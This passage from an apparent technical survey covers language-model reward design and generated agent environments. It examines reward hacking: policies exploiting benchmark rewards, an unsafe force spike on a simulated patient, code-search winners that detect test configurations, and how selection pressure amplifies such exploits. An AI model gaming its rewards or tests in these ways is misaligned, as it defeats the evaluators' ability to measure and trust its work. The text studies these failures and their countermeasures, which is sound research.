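RDA did not use the benchmark's signal during the search. The other methods used the success flag on Meta-World and the reward that came with the tasks on the other three collections. For REvolve, this automatic signal replaced its human viewers.

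REvolve was the strongest method on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method was consistently better than the rest. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, RF-Agent beat REvolve, so the ranking seems to depend on the tasks and the set-up. RDA's results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench, probably because it is easier to tell from a picture whether an arm has pressed a button than whether a robot is helping a patient properly.

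### Which design choices helped

BIRD's developers then switched on 30 individual design choices in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever they applied, and measured the effect on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- using task success as the fitness
- giving the language model a summary of the training results
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end.

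The other 26 had small or uncertain effects. They include a population of 16 surviving rewards, repeated ratings by the vision-language model and a set of tips on reward writing. Some may still help on particular tasks, since results varied a good deal between tasks.

BIRD also includes a comparison missing from Eureka's experiments: it gives independent attempts the full budget. On the ten Meta-World tasks, a single batch of 80 unrevised rewards did about as well as ten rounds of eight with revision between rounds. With only 16 candidates, revision helped on three harder tasks, such as inserting a peg, and made no clear difference on the other seven. So revision seems to matter most when the task is hard and the budget is small.

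To see how far simple choices could go, the developers started from RDA and tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The result, ERA-U, keeps RDA's video judge and adds five changes:

- The language model explains the idea behind each reward before writing the code.
- The loop evaluates each policy at its own-reward peak.
- The judge gives a score on a continuous scale.
- The judge receives data on the simulator's state along with the pictures.
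- A new reward replaces the current best one only if it scores higher.

Several of the 24 configurations also included a check before training, which tested whether a reward function scored an expert's behaviour higher than random behaviour. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so the developers dropped it. This suggests that such simple checks filter out very little when a strong model writes the reward functions.

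A second recipe, ERA-S, differs from ERA-U only in that it ranks the candidates by the same signal as Eureka instead of by the judge's rating. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second in a ranking pooled over all 21 tasks, and they kept these places when the developers left out the tasks they had used to design the recipes. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA.

ERA-S and ERA-U differ only in their source of fitness, so comparing them is close to a direct test of the two sources. Apart from one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average on nine tasks and ERA-U on three. They tied on one, and older methods led on the other seven. ERA-U's video judge was therefore a usable but somewhat weaker substitute. However, the final ranking used the benchmarks' own scores, which are closely related to the signal ERA-S searched with, so it cannot show which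 recipe produced behaviour people would want.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

To find out, two of BIRD's developers watched 257 clips of trained policies. They rated each clip for completion (whether the policy did the task) and, outside MuJoCo, for naturalness (whether it did the task in the way they expected). They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

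| Collection | Clips | Rank correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have different causes. On Assistax, viewers gave higher ratings than the benchmark. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away for viewers to see whether the tool touched the right spot, which the benchmark measured. On HumanoidBench, viewers gave much lower ratings than the benchmark, because the shipped reward gave credit for upright forward motion that they did not regard as walking.

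The exact correlations are uncertain because the study had only two raters, both of whom helped write it. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributes only two tasks. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). The study's small size matters less for the worst cases, because most people would probably recognise them at once.

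Nine of the 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench earned more than 75% of the shipped reward, but a high score did not indicate a normal gait. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed their limbs frantically. Nearly all the other policies looked unnatural too.

This alone does not prove that the shipped reward is at fault. Learning algorithms often find strange solutions, and the candidate rewards might have encouraged them. The shipped reward might score a normal walk higher, but none of the candidates produced one. To test this, BIRD's developers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. No learning algorithm or candidate reward shaped these policies, yet they earned about as much of the shipped reward as the nine learned ones, so the high scores must come from the shipped reward itself.

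The formula for walking helps explain how this happens. It multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort. None of these terms measures which way the body faces or how the legs move. Any search that ranks policies by this score can therefore end with a policy that hops, even with a better learning algorithm or a better writer of candidate rewards.

An Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch also earned at least 75% of the shipped reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The shipped reward includes terms for contact force, but its total over 1,000 steps can stay high despite one dangerous moment. The same policy did poorly on a separate Assistax score that represents human preferences, so checking that score as well would have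 exposed the problem.

A video judge would not have been a reliable replacement for the shipped reward. For policies with low benchmark scores, the vision-language model's completion ratings were about as close to the benchmark as human ratings were. For high-scoring policies, the model's ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for people. Errors in the benchmark may explain some of the model's error, but the human ratings were compared with the same benchmark and came closer. The judge therefore becomes less able to choose between policies as they improve during a search. The model also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the developers noticed this only when they inspected the clips.

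### Comments from people

One remedy is to let people describe what is wrong with a policy. Ma and colleagues recognised in the Eureka paper that the given fitness score may not match what people want, and that some open-ended tasks have no such score. For a humanoid learning to run, they replaced the automatic training summary with a person's written comments on the desired behaviour and what to correct, and GPT-4 revised the reward in response.

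Twenty people unfamiliar with the work then watched two videos in random order. One showed the policy trained with the Eureka reward that scored highest on the original fitness, and the other showed the policy shaped by the comments. A large majority preferred the latter, which ran a bit slower but had the safer, more stable gait requested in the comments. The fitness for this task rewards speed, so a search that relied on it would have discarded the policy that most people preferred.

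The study covers only one task and one pair of policies. Still, it suggests that comments can require less feedback than rankings, because a person can look at one policy and name its fault, whereas rankings would reveal that fault only indirectly, through many choices between videos. But the person has to notice the fault first. Comments based on video could correct a frantic gait, yet might well miss excessive force on a patient's arm.

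### Diagnosing a reward from a short training run

Another remedy compares two numbers from the same training run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats a poor reward as a bug to diagnose. Its experiments mainly use small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one case, the language model's reward function gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. The paper calls this failure "reward flooding".

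Their method trains a policy for 500 episodes, applies a few fixed rules and sends any warnings back to the language model, which revises the reward. This happens up to three times before full training. There are two rules that can apply in a run of this length:

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the policy may be exploiting the reward.
- If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, the reward may be too weak to guide learning.

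A third rule, for learning that has stalled, needs more than 1,000 episodes and never applied in the standard runs.

The next table shows final success rates on two of the harder grid worlds. DoorKey requires the agent to fetch a key and open a door, and KeyCorridor adds a search along a corridor. Each refined version gives the language model more information than the one above it.

| Reward used in training | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
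|---|---|---|
| The environment's sparse reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the language model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Refined with training numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Refined with numbers and a general list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Refined with numbers, the list and warnings about this run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list seems to account for much of the improvement, especially on KeyCorridor. The warnings may add something, but with ten runs per version, their effect is within the noise. In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the list and a full description of the environment before the first attempt. Refinement made no statistically reliable difference for any of the three models on either task. They also tested a small population search with the same number of model calls and training episodes. Its average success rates were higher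 on both tasks, but again not reliably so.

The first rule also produced false alarms. Simulated running and hopping tasks have no yes-or-no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero in every run, while the average reward was around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged reward hacking every time, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. With an equal number of training episodes, the hopping robot scored 525 with this method and 882 with the environment's ordinary reward.

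Wang and colleagues replaced the rule on these tasks with a check on whether the score was falling or had stagnated. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve results. The original rule may also have raised false alarms in the grid worlds, where success is well defined. In a test with only three runs per version, switching it off raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. A policy can collect intermediate rewards long before it learns to complete the whole task, and the rule cannot distinguish this from an exploit.

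Even a well-calibrated version of the rule depends on the success measure. The humanoid that hops backwards scores well on HumanoidBench's measure, so a rule that uses this measure would not flag the behavior.

### Questions to ask before a search

Most of these problems are easier to find before a search than after it, when hundreds of candidates have already passed through the same score. Useful questions include:

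- **Can someone write a policy that scores well without the skill?** Scripting a few deliberate cheats requires no training, and each one that succeeds shows what the score needs to exclude.
- **Does the score put known behaviours in the right order?** The test set should include good, mediocre and bad attempts, and people who did not design the score should rank them.
- **What harm could a policy do without losing points?** Force, speed and damage may need limits of their own, which apply to the worst moment of an attempt and not just to the average.
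- **Does the judge have the information it needs?** For a video judge, this means checking the camera angles and adding measurements that the pictures cannot show.
- **Can the score separate a good policy from a very good one?** If it can't, later rounds of the search will select mostly on noise.
- **Does every part of the score have a meaning on this task?** A success rate that is always zero because nobody defined success will mislead any rule that uses it.
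- **Which measure will stay out of the search?** It should rest on different information from the fitness, so that one blind spot does not affect both.

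## How harder selection magnifies errors in the score

Any fitness score overrates some policies. An outer loop that tries more candidates is more likely to find a good reward, but also more likely to find one whose policy the score overrates. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how the score's errors are distributed among the top-ranked candidates.

### What an outer loop can filter out

The central argument has four steps:

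1. The inner loop trains the policy to earn reward. If the reward has a flaw that the policy can discover, training tends to produce a policy that exploits it.
2. The outer loop does not inspect the reward. It receives only the fitness of the trained policy, so it discards a flawed reward only if the flaw lowers that fitness.
3. A flaw that harms the intended skill but leaves the fitness unchanged survives or disappears by chance.
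4. A flaw that raises the fitness gives its reward an advantage, so the outer loop selects for it.

Suppose a robot has to bring someone a full cup of water, and the fitness function checks only whether the cup is on the table within ten seconds. One reward function gives points for gripping the cup, so the robot never lets go, the fitness score is zero, and the loop discards that reward function. Another produces jerky movements that spill some water, which doesn't affect the score. A third gives points for speed. The robot slams the cup down and spills most of the water, but it meets the time limit more often than a careful robot would, so the loop keeps this reward function.

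An outer loop can therefore correct a reward that disagrees with the fitness, but not an error in the fitness itself. The humanoid that earned a high benchmark score by hopping backwards is a real example. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes another, in a search for fast programs for graphics processors. A language model proposed one new program at a time, and the loop kept each one that scored better than the current program on a visible set of configurations. The loop selected only for a better score, but the winning programs repeatedly contained branches that checked which configuration was running.

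The argument fails if the search cannot reach any flaw that raises the score. The score only has to be accurate for the policies that the candidates can produce. An error that is the same for every candidate is also harmless, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*). An exploit may also be too rare for the search to find. But these exceptions can stop applying when the search changes. Longer training, a better language model or a simulator with more possible actions can bring new policies within reach, including some that a previously reliable score overrates.

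### When the error is ordinary noise

Suppose each candidate has a true value V, which stands for how well its policy has learned the intended skill, and that

fitness = V + e

where e is an error independent of V. Let both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outer loop draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest fitness.

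Let m be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The sum V + e has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected fitness is √2·m. Since V and e have the same variance, each contributes half of this on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore m/√2, or about 0.71m.

One Eureka batch has n = 16 candidates, one run has 80, and five runs have 400. For these sizes, m is about 1.77, 2.43 and 2.97, and the winner's expected true value is 1.25, 1.72 and 2.10. More searching still helps, but half of the winner's apparent gain is error. A designer who treats the fitness as the true value would expect 4.20 from the best of 400 candidates and get 2.10.

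The half comes from the equal spreads. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, in which the real share of the gain is

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. This share can shrink during a search. Once most candidates are good, their true values differ less, while the error may vary as much as before. If the standard deviation of V falls to 0.5, only 20% of the winner's lead over the other candidates is real.

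### When a few candidates exploit the score

Now suppose that 1% of candidates exploit the fitness and that each of these outranks every honest candidate. The winner is honest only if all n candidates are honest, so the probability that the winner is an exploit is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 15% for 16 candidates, 55% for 80 and 98% for 400. The table also combines this model with the previous one, with an exploit's true value set to 0, the same as an average candidate's.

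| Candidates | True value of the winner, noise only | Chance that the winner is an exploit | True value of the winner, noise and exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 1.06 |
| 80 | 1.72 | 55% | 0.77 |
| 400 | 2.10 | 98% | 0.04 |

In the combined model, the true value peaks at just over 20 candidates. With 400, the search does little better than picking a reward at random, although the winner's fitness keeps rising.

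A random sample of 30 candidates has a 74% chance of containing no exploits, so a small audit would probably miss the problem. The search compares hundreds of candidates and puts any exploits at the top, so inspecting the highest-scoring candidates is much more informative than inspecting a random sample of the same size.

### Why the tail of the error matters

The two models differ in the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Suppose a candidate has a fitness of 10, and its true value V is again standard normal. If the error is also standard normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10, so a very high score is good evidence of real quality. If the error instead follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much thicker tails, a true value of 0 with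 an error of 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as 5 and 5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalized this as a theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They considered the candidates whose V + e exceeds a threshold and raised that threshold without limit. If the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average V of these candidates falls back to the average of the whole population. If the error has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, their average V grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

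*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to true values with an upper limit, such as a success rate. It studied a language model that writes N answers and a scoring program that picks the one with the highest score. The same mathematics applies to an outer loop with independent candidates. With independent normal errors, the winner's true value keeps approaching the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average.

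The true value may not start to fall until the number of candidates is very large. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues found a clear decline for the heaviest tails. For a t-distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal, the true value was still rising at 512, although it must eventually fall. Good results from a search so far are therefore only weak evidence that a search ten times as large would go well.

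When 1% of candidates are exploits, the errors are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because they are bounded. In a search of practical size they have a similar effect, since most candidates near the top are there because of error. Capping the fitness does not help. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, as Gui and colleagues show, so compressing the scale leaves the same winner, and cutting off the top only creates ties. For example, a success rate cannot exceed 1, but an exploit that scores 1.0 still beats an honest policy that scores 0.9.

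### Overoptimisation in practice

The classic measurements come from language models trained on human preferences. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, as a stand-in for human judgement. They called its verdict the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and selected answers by the smaller models' scores, from as many as 60,000 answers at a time. The gold score first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

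gold score = d·(α − β·d), with d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

where α measures the initial benefit of selection and β how fast the errors catch up. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Since d grows slowly, from 1.35 for 16 answers to 2.23 for 400, selecting among answers is a fairly gentle form of optimisation. Larger imitation models, and more data to train them on, reduced the damage. Reinforcement learning against the same models also produced a rise and a fall.

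Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the smaller models had learned from. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. Heavy tails are another possible explanation, but Kwa and colleagues examined two other reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. They suggest that the error in Gao and colleagues' experiment depended on the true value.

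Light-tailed errors can lose their benefit when they depend on a candidate's true value. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but has normally distributed, zero-mean noise for average ones. The highest scores then go to average candidates with large errors, and under extreme selection the expected true value returns to 0. Gui and colleagues show that if the noise is greatest for the worst candidates, selection can do worse than a random choice.

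A formula from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) indicates how soon this can happen. Suppose correct answers have a higher average score than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. Both sets of scores are normal. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²) )

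If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, n* is about 260. Raising the larger standard deviation to 1.5 lowers n* to about 7. A kind of reward with erratic scores can therefore dominate a large reward search even if it is worse on average.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. In the worst case, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs gave a correct program 17 percentage points less often than picking one at random. Selection can make results worse even when the score has good average accuracy, as happened in one of their simulations, where the score ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

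These results are about answers scored by neural networks, so they do not give a failure rate for reward search, but they do suggest that overoptimisation is far from universal. However, reward functions and generated environments are code, and a policy that finds a loophole in code can often use it every time. This makes the rare, large errors of the rare-exploit model plausible.

### Revised candidates inherit flaws

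Both numerical models assume that candidates are independent. But Eureka generates its later batches by revising the previous winner, so if a candidate wins through an exploit, that exploit is likely to reappear in most of the next batch.

Inheritance also makes complicated exploits easier to find. Suppose an exploit needs two changes to a reward, each of which appears in 1% of new candidates. The chance that at least one of 80 independent candidates has both is 0.8%. Now suppose the search generates the 80 candidates in five batches of 16, revising the winner of each batch to produce the next. If either change is enough to win a batch, the chance of ending up with both is about 26%. Real improvements accumulate in the same way, which is the reason to revise rewards.

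Once all the candidates in a batch share a flaw, it adds about the same amount to every score and no longer affects which one wins. A candidate that repairs the flaw loses that extra score and is at a disadvantage. The loop can then keep improving other parts of the reward while selecting against repairs to the flaw.

Starting several independent searches breaks this line of descent. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three program-search methods with different numbers of starts and iterations. On one task, the method that looked worst with one start was the best with 40. On another, the best number of iterations was well below the usual number, so extra starts would have been a better use of the budget. However, restarts do not protect against a faulty fitness function if the same function is used to choose between the runs, because a single run that finds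 the exploit will be selected.

### Lucky runs and flattering checkpoints

Luck in training is a separate source of error. Two training runs on the same reward can produce very different results because each starts from different random numbers, set by a *seed*. A search that trains each candidate only once therefore selects partly for lucky seeds.

Retraining the winner gives a fair estimate of how good it is, but recovering a better reward that lost through bad luck requires retraining several finalists. In the noise model, if e is luck alone, the highest-scoring of 80 candidates, each trained once, has an expected true value of 1.72. Retraining the top five four times each and choosing by the new results raises this to a little over 2. This takes 100 training runs and does nearly as well as choosing from 400 candidates trained once each.

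In this model, giving every candidate several runs from the start wastes runs. If 80 runs are split among 16 candidates, five each, the selected candidate's expected true value is 1.61, compared with 1.72 for 80 candidates with one run each. It is better to run many candidates once and then repeat runs only for the finalists.

Choosing the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, adds another layer of selection. When Ma and colleagues retrained their final rewards, they scored each run by the best of ten checkpoints. They did this for every method, but it still favours unstable training. Suppose one reward gives a steady success rate of 0.60 and another fluctuates around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ten checkpoints vary independently, the unstable reward's best checkpoint will average about 0.70.

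Part of this advantage comes from noise in the test, and choosing the checkpoint on one set of test episodes and scoring it on another removes that part. The checkpoint can also be chosen without using the fitness, by taking the one where the policy earned the most under its own reward. This helped in BIRD's experiments.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Even when fitness is measured perfectly, it depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative in the training set-ups used to choose it but loses to that alternative over a wider range of set-ups. This can happen because the reward suits a particular learning rate, even if it has no flaw an agent could exploit.

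In their gridworld, agents trained on one reward function averaged about 94,000 sated steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. Each average is over 1,000 repetitions, so the difference is not due to luck. They also ranked 107 reward functions under each of four learning algorithms. Rank correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25, and the best reward function differed in five of the six pairs.

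People who design rewards by hand run into the same problem. Of the 22 experts who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert discarded a reward that produced 138,092 sated steps with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that produced 1,031. The test is strict, since a reward can fail it by doing poorly with an algorithm that its designer never meant to use. All of the evidence also comes from one small gridworld. The reward formula that Chirra and colleagues evolved for imitation learning did work with new algorithms.

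For an outer loop, overfitting matters most when the final training differs from the training used in the search. If the set-up never changes, a reward that suits it especially well is no problem. But someone who ranks rewards by briefly training small policies, then trains a large one with the top-ranked reward, assumes that the ranking carries over. Testing a few finalists in the final set-up checks this assumption.

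### Limiting the damage

The right countermeasure depends on the source of the error. Retraining with fresh seeds corrects for luck but not for a flaw in the fitness, and it takes a few extra training runs for each finalist. Adding a different learning algorithm or different settings to the retraining also tests for overfitting, but someone has to tune the additional set-up, or a good reward may fail because of poor tuning.

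A second fitness measure, kept out of the search, can reveal flaws in the first. *Gaming Without an Attacker* scored one hidden configuration once, after the search had ended. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) goes further by testing a searched reward in the presence of an exploit that was absent from the selection environment. In the rare-exploit model, suppose the second measure accepts one exploit in ten and every honest candidate. If the designer goes down the ranking until a candidate passes, the chance of selecting an exploit falls from 98% to 33% with 400 candidates, and from 55% to 8% with 80.

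A second measure protects against errors in the score only if it has different weaknesses, which may require new instruments or human judges. It also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A designer who repeats the search until a winner passes is selecting on the second measure too, and will eventually find an exploit that passes both. After a few rounds, the designer needs a third measure to get an unbiased final result.

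Stopping the search early limits how far it reaches into the tail. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a maximum number of answers for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test it. Compared with always choosing from 32 answers, the limit raised the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point overall, but by about nine points in the six bad combinations. Choosing the limit requires already knowing the true value of enough candidates to see where the decline begins. Stopping too early also loses true value. In the noise model, stopping at 16 candidates instead of 400 reduces the expected true value from 2.10 to 1.25.

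A softer rule picks a candidate at random, favoring high scores, so one overrated candidate doesn't automatically win. Gui and colleagues found that this did about as well as their limit. For robots that choose between possible actions, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit, because no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success. The rule also sometimes passes over the best candidate when the scores are right.

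Worst-case scoring guards against exploits during the search by calculating several measures for each policy and using the lowest as the fitness. An exploit then has to score well on every measure, whereas an average would let a very high score on one make up for a low score on another. The measures need comparable scales, and each adds computation to the evaluation of every candidate. The method can also reject good policies. If each of three measures independently gives a low score to 10% of good policies, the loop will undervalue 27% of them. A broken measure that always returns zero makes all candidates look equally bad. Because the search optimises against every measure in the set, the designer still needs a separate measure that the search doesn't use.

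## Generating an environment, its tasks and its verifier

A reward function is one program, but an environment for a language-model agent has several parts that must be consistent. If the task is to issue a refund, the database needs an order that qualifies, a tool has to carry out the refund, and the verifier has to recognise the result. Even when each part a task generator writes looks plausible, the task may be impossible to complete or the verifier may accept a wrong result.

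### From a specification to an accepted task

The usual procedure has six stages. An invented system for booking meeting rooms shows what each one produces:

1. The specification describes the setting and the intended skill, here choosing a room that meets several conditions at once.
2. The state and the tools are code. One table lists the rooms and another lists the bookings. The tool `search_rooms` takes a date and returns the free rooms with their sizes and prices. The tool `book_room` takes a room, a date and a name, and adds a booking if the room is free. Its description asks for the surname first.
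3. The task is an instruction: "Book Ana Diaz the cheapest free room for at least six people on 12 May."
4. The reference solution is a sequence of tool calls that does the task: search for 12 May, then book Cedar for "Diaz, Ana".
5. The verifier compares the bookings before and after an attempt. It passes the attempt if the only change is one new booking, for Cedar, on 12 May, under "Diaz, Ana".
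6. Acceptance checks run the parts together, and the pipeline repairs or discards whatever fails.

The database starts with these rooms:

| Room | Seats | Price | On 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 4 | £20 | free |
| Birch | 8 | £60 | free |
| Cedar | 6 | £45 | free |
| Dogwood | 10 | £40 | taken by Ben Okoro |

### Which part comes first

Real pipelines write these parts in different orders, and each part constrains the ones that come after it.

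*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) starts with documents that describe a set of tools. A language model infers from them which attributes the database needs and writes the tools in Python. The pipeline then draws a graph in which an arrow connects two tools if the model rates the output of one as likely to be a valid input for the other. Random walks through the graph produce thousands of tool sequences. The model merges sequences, removes redundant steps and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up prices. It then fills in the database and writes a task to match a sequence. The pipeline runs the sequence and stores the final state of the database. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the database in exactly that state and 0 otherwise. Every task has a working solution because the pipeline creates the solution first. The weak point is the instruction, which has to give a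 natural reason for steps that came from a random walk.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent World Model, a system that generates tasks before it builds the environment for them. A language model expands 100 website names into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and writes ten tasks for each. The tasks serve as requirements for the database, the sample data, the tools and finally the verification code. The pipeline runs the generated code and returns any error messages to the model, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code, and generation with GPT-5 cost about $57 per 100 samples.

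No stage of this pipeline writes a reference solution, so the fact that an environment runs without errors does not show that its tasks are possible. Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged 14.0% of the tasks to be blocked, and the other found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks to be blocked. In training, 24% to 28% of the tasks were never solved, depending on the size of the model. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some of the unsolved tasks are probably impossible, and it is hard to tell which without reference solutions.

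*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) starts with a blueprint that sets out the solution, what the environment must contain and what the verifier will check. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his metal suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark" this quarter. The blueprint specifies which deliveries count and which target applies. It also adds distractors, such as a target of 85% that belongs to a different measure. The pipeline then builds the tables and calculates the answer from them: 78 of 96 deliveries were on time, or 81.25%, which is below the correct target of 90%. This avoids relying on a figure that the model proposed before writing the tables, which might not match them. A separate check looks for other equally defensible answers.

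AutoGym also repairs faulty parts, and the results show that a defect can easily make a task look difficult. Before repair, 57% of 350 tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, which means it scored below 0.30 on average. After three rounds of repair, 280 tasks remained and 39% of them were hard. The number of hard tasks therefore fell from about 200 to 109. Even if all 70 discarded tasks were hard, repair must have made at least 20 others easier.

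*Envs-FORGE*, by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), starts with an existing task for a command-line agent. The system chooses whether to make the task harder, easier or just different, based on how often the current policy solves it. A language model then rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and software environment together, because changing only the instruction could leave tests that no longer match it. The system accepts the new task only if it passes some formal checks and the reference solution earns a reward of 1.

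| System | Starts from | How it defines success | Amount used in training or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoForge | tool documents | final state after running a tool sequence | 10 environments, 1,078 tasks |
| Agent World Model | scenarios and tasks | code that compares states, plus a model judge | 526 environments, 3,315 tasks |
| AutoGym | a blueprint | answer calculated from the finished environment | 577 office tasks in two sets |
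| Envs-FORGE | an existing task | tests that the reference solution passes | 100 tasks |

### Results from training

Three of these systems improved agents' scores on benchmarks not used in training. After training in AutoForge's environments, a model with 30 billion parameters improved on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Its scores rose from 26.3% to 76.3% on telecom tasks, from 58.8% to 74.8% on retail tasks and from 58% to 62% on airline tasks. The training began with imitation of successful attempts, so the gains cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone.

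Agent World Model raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls tools correctly, from 53.8 to 65.9. But the model's score on the benchmark's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was an extra reward rule that gave −1 for any step without a correctly formatted tool call, and so also penalised refusals. The smaller and larger models in the experiment showed almost no change on the hallucination tests.

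The number of environments also mattered. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on only ten made it much worse, probably through overfitting. Results improved with 100 environments and again with 526. AutoForge succeeded with ten, but it used about 100 tasks per environment, a larger model and the imitation stage, so there is no general minimum.

Wu and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 100 tasks from Envs-FORGE. Its success rate on tb-core, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 40.0% to 49.2%, compared with 46.8% for the best of three fixed methods of rewriting tasks. All the methods used the same acceptance checks, so the comparison supports choosing a different kind of rewrite for each task but does not measure how much the checks contributed.

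AutoGym's main experiments measure difficulty instead. Noronha and colleagues generated 300 tasks with Agent World Model for comparison and kept 217 after reviewing the verifiers and environments by hand. Of these, 90% were easy for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 66% of tasks written by human experts and 51% to 55% of AutoGym's.

### Should code or a language model simulate the world?

All four systems run the environment as code. A language model could instead invent each tool's response, answering a call to `search_rooms` with a plausible list of rooms without consulting a database. Huang and colleagues note that this avoids programming errors but sacrifices realism. A simulated response can also contradict an earlier one, for example by listing Cedar as free after the agent has booked it.

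Wang and colleagues compared their code environments with a version simulated by GPT-5, keeping the same tasks and tools. Training in the code environments gave better overall results for all three model sizes on all three benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.8 on BFCLv3 before training, 65.9 after training with code and 52.5 after training with the simulation. Other gaps were much smaller, such as 33.5% with code against 31.3% with the simulation on τ²-bench. Code is also faster than a language model. In AutoForge's training runs, the language models took six times as long as the environment.

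A mixed design uses a language model only when an action has to change the environment permanently. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used this design for simulated websites in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*. Fixed rules handle scrolling, typing and moving between pages. When the agent submits an order, a language model proposes the change to the database, and code rejects the proposal if it alters the wrong fields or breaks a rule.

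This design matched a reference execution in 96.3% of cases, compared with 97.1% when a language model simulated every step, and it used 3,900 tokens per episode instead of 22,400. Without the code that checks each proposal, the match rate fell to 88.2%. Zhang and colleagues' version without a language model reached 71.5%, but it made no permanent changes, so its result is weak evidence about environments like AutoForge's, where code performs the changes.

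Conversations are harder to program, so AutoForge uses GPT-4.1 to play the customer. If the simulated customer gives the wrong date, the agent may do everything right and still fail. Cai and colleagues use another model to find such attempts and exclude them from training. Without this step, the reward declined late in training. Errors by the simulated customer also affect benchmark scores. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 as the customer raised the same trained agent's telecom score from 76.3% to 90.4%.

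### Tests, state checks and model judges

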